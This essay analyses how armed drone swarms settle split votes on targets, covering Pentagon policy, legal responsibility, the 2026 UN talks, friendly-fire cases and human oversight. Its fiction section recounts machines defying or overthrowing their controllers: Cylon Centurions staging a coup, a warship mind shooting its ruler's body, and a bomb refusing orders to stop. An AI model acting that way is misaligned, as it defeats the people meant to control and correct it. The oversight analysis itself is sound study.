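The main American policy on these weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, whose current version dates from January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces field them.

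An autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, are subject to a stricter rule when they are on uncrewed vehicles. If they lose contact, they must not select new targets on their own.

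Auterion's drones, which carry on after losing contact with their operator, would comply with the rule on lost contact as long as they attacked only targets the operator had chosen. The eight drones that jamming had split into two groups of four are a harder case, because they were still deciding what the vehicle was. They would have to hold fire if the Pentagon had approved them as semi-autonomous, but if it had approved them as autonomous, losing contact alone would not require them to stop, provided they stayed within their limits.

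The directive has no separate rule for a group whose members disagree. A commander could create one by making agreement a limit on the mission, for example by requiring five votes out of eight. A group without enough votes would then have to stop or ask the operator. If jamming prevented it from asking, it would have to hold fire by default.

In June 2026, a presidential memorandum told the defense secretary to issue a policy update as part of a drive to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update to the definitions. No public replacement for the Pentagon's directive had appeared by November, when Lundgren and Wood were still quoting the 2023 definition as the department's.

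The Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on an expected shift from systems in which people initiate actions to ones in which AI initiates them while people monitor. The chapter raises the possibility that the speed of war will require "completely autonomous systems". It also calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

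### Who answers for a wrongful attack?

A commander who deliberately sends drones to attack civilians commits a war crime, as with any other weapon. Most wrongful attacks by a group of machines would be less clear-cut, because the commander would have expected the drones to find a lawful target, such as military trucks. International criminal law generally requires intent and knowledge, and an honest mistake about the target usually does not meet that standard.

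Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes that they knew or should have known their subordinates were committing. That rule requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a drone can't commit one. Prosecutors would therefore have to look at the commander's own decision to launch, including whether the commander knew that the group would fire on a 2–1 vote and that refugees were using the road. A commander whose supplier had said only that the drones "confirm one another's targets" would have a better excuse, though the duty to verify might have required asking the supplier for more detail.

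The designer of the decision rule may have had more influence on the outcome. An engineer who sets k = 2 instead of k = 3, or makes attack the default, settles many future disputes in advance. But the engineer probably made that choice years earlier, without knowing about the crossroads, so it would be hard to prove criminal intent in any particular attack. Suing the manufacturer may also be difficult, because American courts often protect military contractors that built what the government specified and warned it of known dangers.

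An officer usually approves the rule after the engineer designs it and before the commander launches the drones. That officer may be the best person within an armed force to hold responsible, because they can see the test results and know where the drones will operate. Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to review the legality of any new weapon or method of warfare, which gives them an occasion to assign this responsibility. A useful review would cover the voting threshold, the weights and the default as well as the warhead.

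The state's responsibility is simpler to establish, because nobody needs to prove that a particular engineer or officer had a guilty mind. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may owe compensation for violations. Enforcement is the practical obstacle, because another state may have to bring the claim and find a court with jurisdiction.

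Coalitions complicate responsibility. Suppose drones from two countries vote to attack a vehicle, while a third country's drone correctly identifies it as an ambulance and votes to hold. If the group assigns the attack to the third drone because it is nearest, that drone's state would be responsible for the strike. The other two states might share responsibility for assisting if they knew the circumstances. An ally could avoid being put in the third state's position by insisting that none of its drones ever attacks a target it voted against.

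States at the UN talks have at least rejected the idea that nobody is responsible. The draft they discussed in March 2026, from December 2025, included the principle that responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed this principle in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) and added that people can be held meaningfully responsible only if they have meaningful control over the weapon. Panama's delegate likewise argued that human control is needed to work out who is legally responsible for a violation.

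### What a record of dissenting votes would change

After a wrongful attack, investigators have to reconstruct what the attackers knew. If the group records only its final decision, the file might read "military truck, attack approved". A full record would also show that one drone classified the vehicle as an ambulance, the confidence level of that classification, when the drone's vote arrived and whether anyone saw the vote.

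Those details could change who is responsible. If the dissent appeared on the commander's screen before the attack, the commander would have to explain why they went ahead. If the software discarded it, the people who designed and approved the software would have to answer for that. If it arrived after the bomb had hit, it would not be evidence of what the attackers knew, though it might help engineers fix a slow link.

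Investigators could easily infer too much from a dissenting vote. The three drones in the earlier calculations are each right 90% of the time and attack by majority vote. The table shows how often an attack by these drones would have a dissenting vote on record, first if their errors are independent and then if they share a single judgment 30% of the time.

| How the drones err | Attacks on real targets with a dissent | Wrongful attacks with a dissent |
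|---|---|---|
| Independently | 25% | 96% |
| With a shared judgment 30% of the time | 18% | 38% |

To judge what a dissent meant, investigators would need the records of all the attacks. If the units' errors were independent, nearly every wrongful attack would have an overruled warning on file, but so would a quarter of the attacks on real targets. An investigator who read only the files on wrongful attacks might conclude from the warnings that the commander had been reckless.

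If the drones tend to make the same mistakes, most wrongful attacks would have a unanimous vote on file, and that vote would look like careful verification. The file should therefore include the images and the software versions, so that investigators can check whether the three votes were based on independent observations.

Armed forces may be reluctant to keep such records, which could be used as evidence against their own officers. Software that merges the units' labels before anyone sees them would avoid creating that evidence. Commanders may also hold fire too readily if they know that every dissent is recorded. A legal requirement to keep the votes would at least stop forces from gaining an advantage by deleting them, and the UN experts came close to recommending something similar.

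### The text of September 2026

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on elements for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. They adopted a non-binding report by consensus, officially on 4 September 2026.

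Its definition largely follows the standard one, but the chair recorded an understanding that matters for groups of drones. If people pick out a particular enemy formation, the drones are attacking a "specific group of targets" that people have chosen. But a system still counts as autonomous if people name only a category, such as military trucks, and the system works out which objects to attack. Drones that vote on whether a vehicle is a truck would therefore count as autonomous.

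An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes an autonomous weapon system as a combination of "one or more weapons and technological components". Under that wording, a whole swarm, including the software that tallies its votes, could count as one weapon system. States would then have to apply the rules on human control to the swarm's decision rule as well as to each drone.

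The experts argued at length over what to call that control. Earlier drafts had "human judgment and control", which the chair changed to "control and human judgment". Israel supported the change because some readers might think the original required a person to control the weapon continuously. In its view, people can exercise judgment through system design, mission planning and activation. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only part of the controls an armed force needs. Bangladesh warned that human involvement must not become merely remote or procedural. The ICRC's delegate took a position between these, saying that people need not directly control the weapon but must control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack.

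In the crossroads case, an officer who chose a threshold of three votes before the mission has already exercised human judgment under Israel's reading. Under the ICRC's reading, choosing the threshold could be enough only if the officer could foresee and limit its effects on that road on that day.

The chair also removed a paragraph that dealt partly with manufacturing. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, he did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that further cuts before adoption removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The final version also narrowed the applicable law from international law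 in general to humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. According to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgment.

For split votes, the loss of traceability is probably the most important of these cuts. The ICRC's working paper describes a draft that required the operation of an autonomous weapon to be traceable and explainable, which would be hard to achieve without keeping the units' separate votes. The chair presented the adopted report to diplomats a week later, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, and described a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects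 in different circumstances. A force could meet that requirement with good test reports and no record of any particular vote.

The text still includes prohibitions and restrictions, measures on responsibility, and a requirement for control and human judgment. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged states to keep a provision for oversight by a "responsible chain of command", so that a person could assess whether an attack was legal. But states disagree about what even the firmest wording adds. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, declared that "must" in the text reflects only the duties each state already has.

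### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria and five other states proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, and about 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The members decide by consensus, so any of the 128 states can block a new rule.

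The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The expert group has two years to develop it and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement. The ICRC regretted that states had missed an opportunity, and pointed out that in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 of them had called for negotiations.

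Before these meetings, Blanchard argued in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that states have more options than a treaty or nothing, because guidance and political commitments can also change behaviour. This seems especially true of decision rules. Allies could agree to keep a record of every dissenting vote, or to hold fire when a group loses contact before reaching a decision, without waiting for 128 governments to agree. A voluntary promise would be easier to break than a treaty, but a country that broke it would still have to explain why to its partners.

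## Can a human settle the disagreement in time?

A record of dissenting votes helps investigators after an attack, but dissent can prevent the attack only if someone acts on it beforehand. The usual proposal is to send every split decision to a person. At the crossroads, an operator would learn that the drones' labels conflict, look at the images and decide. This works only if the software shows the operator the disagreement, the operator has information that the drones lack, and there is time to use it.

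### Twenty-five referrals an hour

Suppose one operator supervises 50 drones, each drone examines 10 objects an hour, and 5% of these cases end in a dispute. The operator receives 50 × 10 × 0.05 = 25 referrals an hour, or one every 2.4 minutes on average. Referrals don't arrive evenly, so some have to wait while the operator deals with others. The table assumes that referrals arrive at random, each takes the operator the same time, and the operator has no other work.

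| Time per decision | Share of the hour spent deciding | Average wait before the operator starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 42% | 21 seconds |
| 2 minutes | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 3 minutes | 125% | Keeps growing |

If each decision takes two minutes, the operator keeps up overall, but a vehicle moving at 40 km/h travels more than three kilometres during the average wait. If each decision takes three minutes, the backlog grows by five cases an hour.

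A dispute rate of 5% may also be too low. Three drones that are each right 90% of the time and err independently disagree on about 27% of objects. If the 50 drones worked in threes, they would examine about 167 objects an hour and produce 45 disputes, one every 80 seconds.

Designers can reduce this load by choosing which disputes to refer to the operator. If one object in twenty is a real target, 86% of the splits are 2–1 votes to hold. The group could hold fire in those cases, but it would miss about 3% of the real targets as a result. The operator would then receive only the 2–1 votes to attack, about six an hour.

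This kind of filter doesn't help when all the drones make the same mistake, because a unanimous vote never reaches the operator. If the drones share a single judgment 30% of the time, as in the earlier example, 62% of the wrongful attacks that a majority favours have unanimous support. To catch any of those, the operator would also have to check some cases where the drones agree.

Even before drone swarms, the Defense Science Board (1996), a panel that advises the Pentagon, warned that people were struggling to merge the growing number of sources used to identify targets, and called for automated procedures. Automation reduces people's workload, but it can also remove disagreement between sources before anyone sees it. According to *The Question of Swarms Control* (Verbruggen, 2019), operators who only supervise can handle more machines, but they become bored and inattentive, and in an emergency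 they need time to work out what is happening before they can take over. Fleet-wide software such as the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator would increase both the number of referrals to operators and the time needed to understand each one.

### The Patriot batteries of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that can engage targets automatically. On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew guarding an air base in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) summarizes the investigations. The American board concluded that the battery had mistaken the jet for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and had fired in self-defence. The British board found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

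The crew did not receive the evidence that could have corrected the label. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder was probably not working. Other units had a wider picture of the airspace, but the Patriot crew lacked the communications equipment to receive it. The British investigators also criticized the crew's training, the rules of engagement and the criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile. Nobody expected such missiles in that area. Shukla argues that a deliberate pause could have given the system time to classify the jet correctly.

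The Defense Science Board pointed out that friend-or-foe equipment can only separate aircraft that answer from those that don't. It would be a mistake to assume that an aircraft that doesn't answer is hostile, because it could be a friendly jet with a broken transponder. Designers of a swarm would make a similar mistake if they counted a missing vote as a vote to attack.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Scharre's *Army of None*, the Patriot's screens showed a false ballistic missile track. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, which should have left time for a separate decision to fire. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched as soon as the launchers were ready, before the officer could intervene.

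In 2005, a Defense Science Board panel reviewing the Patriot's performance called its operation largely automatic and found that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also noted that real targets had been rare. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software had mislabelled one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones.

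### The cruiser Gettysburg

In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the night of 21 December, the carrier's jets struck Houthi forces in Yemen, who replied with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. Hours later, as two F/A-18F Super Hornets approached the carrier to land, the Gettysburg's crew mistook them for cruise missiles and fired at both. One missile destroyed the first jet after its crew had ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

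The captain had at most about three minutes. Shukla, working from the Navy's redacted report, writes that the ship detected the two tracks at 23:23 GMT and that the first launch was at 23:24. The second launch followed about 40 seconds later. Air Force Times (2025) places both launches between 23:25 and 23:26.

Many people and systems had information that contradicted the missile label. The first jet had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. But the Gettysburg's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and its screens showed the jets as "unknown". The ship's friend-or-foe equipment had failed and restarted five times in the previous five hours, and nobody had reported this up the chain of command. The watch in the ship's control room had just changed, and the new operators did not know about the fault, according to The Washington Times (2025).

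The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and that the radar on the early-warning aircraft overhead had malfunctioned. A Navy officer told TWZ that the friend-or-foe software problem affected ships across the fleet. A second ship with the same software might therefore have repeated the error instead of correcting it.

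Outside the cruiser, a military lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown a cruise missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the staff's battle watch captain still gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The launches were 40 seconds apart, so an order that took almost five minutes could not save either jet.

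The investigators found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the attack, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. They found the captain's decision neither reasonable nor prudent, and thought the admiral should have stopped the second shot. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also criticized the crew for failing to voice concerns and for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites a lack of "forceful backup", its term for crew members challenging a likely mistake.

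Months before the Navy released its report, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three cruisers of the same type, wrote an unofficial account that suggests how dissent may have gone unheeded on the ship. In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, he wrote that one operator had received a friendly reply from the jet before the ship lost track of it. He wrote that another had recognized the jet's radar emissions and pressed a button to report them, but the report got stuck in the computer system. He also wrote that a woman on the carrier had announced over the air defence circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough to get through.

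The strike group operated under command by negation, so the admiral's silence let the attack proceed. Shukla argues that this arrangement suits forces with working equipment and a clear picture of the battle, and that the known faults called for tighter control. A swarm could apply this principle by requiring approval for each attack once its links or sensors fall below a set standard. The swarm would need a way to detect its own faults, which the Gettysburg's new watch lacked.

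Such mistakes still happen. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports that another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026, and that the pilot survived. Three American jets were also mistakenly shot down over Kuwait in March. The F-16 investigation is still open, so it isn't yet clear whether anyone had evidence that could have stopped the attack.

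### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when Soviet early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. He had only minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He correctly reported a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

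Petrov knew things that the satellite software did not take into account. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He was also right not to treat the five warnings as independent evidence, since a single fault in the system could produce them all.

Petrov's case is still weak evidence of how often people would succeed. He could not launch missiles himself, and his superiors might have rejected the warning even if he had passed it on. He later said he had not been certain the alarm was false. Most of the story comes from his own recollections, which became public years afterwards, and it became famous because he was right. An air defence officer who showed the same independence of mind but dismissed a real missile as a false alarm would look negligent.

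### Would operators act on dissent they could see?

People often accept a computer's answer even when other evidence contradicts it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students monitored instruments in a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to point out certain events, students using it responded correctly to 59% of them, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though correct instruments were in view.

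Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course could therefore make operators overconfident in the machines they supervise.

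Even moderate automation bias removes much of the benefit of asking a person. An independent operator who is right 90% of the time adds as much information as a fourth drone, so approval after a 2–1 vote to attack raises the chance of a real target from 32% to 81%. If the operator instead accepts the majority's label half the time without checking and judges independently the other half, approval raises the chance only to 45%. This operator approves about 14 of every 26 non-targets referred after such a vote, compared with about three for the independent operator.

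Showing operators how uncertain a system is can help them. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested pilots in a simulator with a system that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Pilots who could see how the system's confidence was changing stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a wrong response. This is encouraging because the pilots, like air defence crews, had to act under time pressure.

In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), people predicted strangers' incomes with help from an AI model. Seeing the model's confidence scores helped them judge when to trust it, but did not make their final predictions more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge the model lacks. For the same reason, an operator who sees only the labels from three drones, "truck, truck, ambulance", has little basis for a decision. The third drone's image, its viewing angle and a way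 to order another pass would be more useful.

None of these experiments showed operators a split vote among armed machines, so the best display for a swarm remains untested. Designers could also extend the votes-first safeguard by having the operator label the image before seeing the drones' votes, but the operator may not have time for this.

The time people have to intervene was a main concern at a hearing that the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held in Washington on 16 September 2026. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports testimony from Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told lawmakers. She said that AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and questioned whether a person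 supervising several systems could recognize a wrong recommendation and intervene before it caused harm. In many cases, she said, that person lacks the information, time or ability to challenge it.

She did not say in her testimony how often this happens, but the Gettysburg case fits her description. People, not an automatic mode, decided to fire, and the captain had full authority to refuse. The ship's weapon system, Aegis, also gives commanders more control than the Patriot does. Verbruggen notes that someone must insert a physical key before Aegis can fire a missile, and that commanders can set limits for each mission, whereas Patriot crews choose from pre-programmed modes. The captain's authority and these controls could not make up for false information about what was in the sky.

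### Waiting for a yes or a no

An operator may not answer in time, so designers also have to decide what the group does without an answer. It can hold fire until a person approves, or attack unless a person objects. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) calls the first design "human-in-the-loop" and the second "human-on-the-loop". The table compares the two designs for disputed cases, assuming that an operator who answers in time is right 90% of the time. Each cell gives the share of non-targets attacked, then the share of real targets attacked.

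| Cases answered in time | Hold until a person approves | Attack unless a person objects |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% / 90% | 10% / 90% |
| 90% | 9% / 81% | 19% / 91% |
| 50% | 5% / 45% | 55% / 95% |
| 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |

The designs give the same results when the operator always answers, so the choice between them depends only on what should happen when the operator doesn't. Deciding that means weighing the possible mistakes against each other, as in setting a voting threshold. After a 2–1 vote to attack, firing without an answer is therefore much easier to justify on a warship facing missiles than at the crossroads, where real targets are rare.

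The military argument for attacking unless someone objects is strongest in missile defence. Fortune (2024) reported that Houthi attacks had sometimes left sailors only seconds to decide. CNAS explains that Patriot and Aegis have had automatic modes since the 1980s because a large raid could overwhelm human operators. The Defense Science Board made the same point about casualties in general. A force that never fires will lose many people to the enemy, one that fires at everything will hit many of its own, and total casualties are lowest somewhere in between. Better identification lets a commander fire more freely without hitting more friendly forces.

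People can also be the weaker part of the system. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. CNAS attributes the attack to commanders being overloaded by several threats at once, and suggests that better automation for combining data might have prevented it. But CNAS also reports that the Pentagon never fielded LOCAAS, a munition designed to search a wide area for missile launchers without supervision, because officials thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high. A data link could have let a person intervene, but it would have added cost and given an enemy another weakness to exploit.

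In the Tornado and Gettysburg cases, the crews thought they had to fire quickly because they believed the aircraft were missiles. This is a problem for the argument from urgency, because a wrong label can create a false deadline that leaves no time to correct the label. Designers could reduce this risk by calculating the deadline from the object's measured speed, height and course, regardless of its label. They could also have the system show how many seconds remain before the last safe moment to fire, so that the crew can use that time to ask the carrier whether any of its jets are still in the air.

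## How has fiction imagined machines arguing over whether to kill?

The captain of the Gettysburg had about three minutes to decide, and most fielded swarms give a drone no way to object. In fiction, armed machines can argue for as long as the plot needs. Stories can't show how often a decision rule fails, because the author chooses the outcome, but they can show how a rule might behave in a situation its designers never planned for.

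### Three computers and a self-destruct order

In the Japanese animated series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, the organization Nerv defends a city against creatures called Angels. Three supercomputers, the Magi, run Nerv's headquarters and the city government by majority decision, according to EvaGeeks' *Magi*, an article in a fan encyclopedia. Their designer, Naoko Akagi, gave each one a different side of her personality: Melchior is Naoko as a scientist, Balthasar as a mother, and Casper as a woman.

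Blowing up Nerv's headquarters seems to require the consent of all three computers. In an episode from December 1995, a microscopic Angel evolves into a kind of computer, takes over Melchior and tries to start the self-destruct sequence. According to EvaGeeks' *Episode 13*, it can't get clearance from the other two, so it breaks into Balthasar and then starts breaking into Casper. Naoko's daughter Ritsuko installs a program that kills the Angel with one second to spare. The unanimity rule is an inference from this plot, since under majority rule the base would have exploded once the Angel controlled two computers. The film *The End of Evangelion* supports the inference, because Casper's refusal is enough to stop the self-destruction when Ritsuko orders it to kill Nerv's commander.

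When three voters must all agree, two false votes to attack are not enough. The Angel took over two of the computers and nearly took the third, because it could attack them one after another. Unanimity gave Ritsuko time to respond but did not keep the attacker out. Naoko's three personalities did not help either. A scientist and a mother might disagree about whether to destroy a building full of people, but an intruder that rewrites their software doesn't need to persuade them. Ritsuko wrote her program quickly because her mother had left notes about back doors inside Casper. If the other two computers had similar back doors, an enemy who found the notes could have used them against all three.

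The series also assumes that each computer has a stable character, so Casper's refusal reflects that character. The rule would have counted a refusal caused by a broken cable the same way.

### Two reports against one

In Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report" (1956), police arrest people before they commit crimes. Three people who can see the future, called precogs, mumble their visions to computers, which turn the visions into reports. A conviction requires two of the three computers to predict the same future, according to Classics of Science Fiction's *The Minority Report by Philip K. Dick* (2023). The police detain people rather than kill them, so only the two-out-of-three rule carries over to weapons.

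John Anderton, who founded the force, learns that a majority report names him as the future murderer of Leopold Kaplan, a retired general he has never heard of. He looks for the minority report that would clear him and discovers that all three reports differ, because each later report took account of what Anderton would do after learning of the earlier ones.

| Report | What Anderton already knows | Prediction |
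|---|---|---|
| First | Neither of the other reports | He kills Kaplan |
| Second | The first report | He decides not to kill Kaplan |
| Third | The first and second reports | He kills Kaplan after all, to stop an army takeover |

The first and third reports describe different events leading up to the murder, but the system treats them as a majority because both predict it. The same thing could happen at the crossroads if one drone voted to attack because it had identified a truck and another because it had identified a rocket launcher. The votes would agree, but at least one identification would be wrong. Dunkel's simulated munitions avoided some of this problem by combining only matching identifications.

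In the story, the army automatically receives copies of the reports, including the dissenting one, as a safeguard against corruption. Kaplan plans to read this minority report aloud at a rally to discredit the police, which would let the army take over. Anderton has the most to gain from the report, but he wants to keep it from the public to save the system. He shoots Kaplan, which makes the majority's prediction come true.

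Dick's police can't learn from their mistakes either. Anderton credits the system with cutting serious crime by 99.8%, but once the police arrest someone, nobody can find out whether that person would have committed the crime. A wrongful attack, by contrast, leaves evidence for investigators to find, such as a wrecked ambulance.

The plot depends on a prediction that changes when its subject hears about it, whereas drones voting on whether a vehicle is an ambulance don't change what it is. But the driver might notice the first drone and speed away, and the next drone's software might treat this as hostile behaviour. The second drone's vote would then partly reflect the first drone's effect on the driver.

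### A vote of 573 to 571

In the video game *Mass Effect 2* (2010), the geth are software programs that share robot bodies. One robot, Legion, runs 1,183 of them. A breakaway faction, the heretics, has written a virus that would make all other geth join its war against organic life. The virus introduces a tiny arithmetic error, such as returning 1.33381 instead of 1.33382, which changes every conclusion that depends on the result. Legion and the player's character, Commander Shepard, board the heretics' station to stop them. They can blow up the station or use the virus to rewrite the heretics' beliefs.

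Legion's programs vote 573 for rewriting and 571 for destruction. The Mass Effect Wiki notes that 39 programs are unaccounted for and suggests they may have been undecided, abstaining or too low-level to take part. Their votes could easily have reversed the result. If the rule had required a majority of all 1,183 programs, rewriting would have needed 592 votes and fallen 19 short.

If the question had a correct answer and each program independently had a 90% chance of finding it, about 1,030 of the 1,144 votes would have been on the same side. The almost even split therefore suggests that the programs do little better than chance, or that they agree on the facts but disagree about whether killing the heretics is worse than changing their minds by force. In the second case, more data would not settle the disagreement, although Legion says at one point that it needs more.

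Legion leaves the choice to Shepard because, it says, Shepard has fought the heretics. The player can take as long as they like to answer, which few air defence crews can do. But Shepard still decides without an important fact. Legion mentions only after Shepard chooses to rewrite the heretics that the station will release a pulse that damages unshielded organic tissue over a wide area. The human members of the boarding party are inside that area, and a squadmate complains about not being told earlier.

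The human can't choose to hold fire, because the heretics would then release their virus. Leaving the decision to a human also relies on the programs on the losing side accepting it, and they do. In the game's sequel, if Legion has died, its replacement can't understand why Legion left such a choice to an organic being.

### The losers have soldiers

In *Battlestar Galactica*, the Cylons are machines hunting the last human survivors. Seven humanoid models govern them, and the many copies of each model vote as a bloc. By the episode "Six of One", broadcast in April 2008, they have shut down one model, the Number Threes, so a vote among the remaining six can tie.

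In *Battlestar Galactica*, the Cylons vote on whether to lobotomize the Raiders, their living fighter craft, which broke off an assault on the human fleet after detecting members of five missing Cylon models aboard. The Number Ones want to do this so that the Raiders can't refuse to attack again. Battlestar Wiki's *Six of One* records that the Fours and Fives support them, while the Twos, Sixes and Eights are opposed. Sharon Valerii, an Eight, then breaks the tie by voting with the Ones. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Battlestar’s’ frakking Cylon civil war!?* (2008) picked out the line "No one has ever voted against their own model!" from this scene as the key to the episode.

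The losing side does not accept the result. The Centurions, the Cylons' robot soldiers, are fitted with devices that keep them from reasoning for themselves. Natalie, a Six, has these devices removed. The Centurions then object to the treatment of the Raiders and shoot the Ones, Fours and Fives in the room. The attack, which Gizmodo's *Cylon Politics Get Out of Control* describes as a coup, starts a civil war.

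Giving each model one vote makes sense if all its copies think alike, because a million matching votes from the Eights are then hardly better evidence than one. But the rule depends on copies never disagreeing. Valerii's defection should change nothing if the majority of Eights decides how their model votes. If her individual vote counts, the Cylons should be counting millions of others too. In the episode, her vote tips the balance between whole models, and a deleted scene explains it by a romance between her and one of the Ones.

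Battlestar Wiki concludes that the Cylons had no rules for severe disagreement and had never needed any. They had also removed the Threes, who would have been the natural tie-breaker. A swarm of seven can deadlock in the same way if it expels a suspect unit and its designers haven't specified what happens in a 3–3 vote.

The ending applies less well to present-day drones, because it assumes machines that care enough about losing a vote to fight over it. The vote about the Raiders more closely resembles the dispute over how often military AI models should refuse requests. An armed force whose drones kept voting to hold fire might also treat this as a defect to remove, without first checking whether the drones had detected something real.

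### One ruler who gives opposing orders

In Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice* (2013), Anaander Mianaai is the sole ruler of an interstellar empire, and her mind occupies thousands of bodies. She has secretly split into two factions, one of which opposes further conquest. Each faction hides its plans from the other and gives orders with the ruler's full authority, and they never put their disagreement to a vote.

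In Ann Leckie's novel *Ancillary Justice*, a warship's artificial mind also controls human bodies, called ancillaries. The narrator, Breq, was once one of these ancillaries. The ruler, Anaander Mianaai, has many bodies, and one of them orders the ship to execute Lieutenant Awn, an officer the ship is fond of. An ancillary shoots Awn, then shoots the body that gave the order. Mianaai destroys the ship, and only Breq escapes.

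Every order from Mianaai is genuine, so checking codes as a missile crew does would not help the ship. A drone swarm would have the same problem if two officers commanded it from one shared account. The drones would need a rule for contradictory orders from a valid source, such as obeying any order to hold fire until both officers had confirmed the attack.

The novel assumes that copies of one mind can come to want different things. That would be odd for three drones running identical recognition software, but it is more plausible for language models, since runs of the same model often disagreed in the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark. The ship's behaviour is harder to translate into engineering terms. It obeys the order, then moments later punishes the person who gave it, so its last act of dissent comes too late to save Awn.

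### Arguing with a bomb

The comedy *Dark Star* (1974), directed by John Carpenter, follows a run-down spaceship whose crew destroys unstable planets with intelligent talking bombs. Bomb 20 twice receives a false order to prepare for release because of a malfunction, and both times the ship's computer persuades it to return to the bomb bay. The third order is real, but an accident has jammed the release mechanism, and the bomb starts counting down while still attached to the ship.

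In the film *Dark Star*, a bomb refuses the crew's orders to stop its countdown. Lieutenant Doolittle goes outside in a spacesuit and argues that the bomb knows the world only through its sensors, so it can't be sure it ever received a genuine order to explode. The bomb suspends its countdown to think this over, then decides that it can be certain only of its own existence and that its one purpose is to explode. As SF Encyclopedia's *Dark Star* entry recounts, it announces "Let there be light!" and explodes, destroying the ship.

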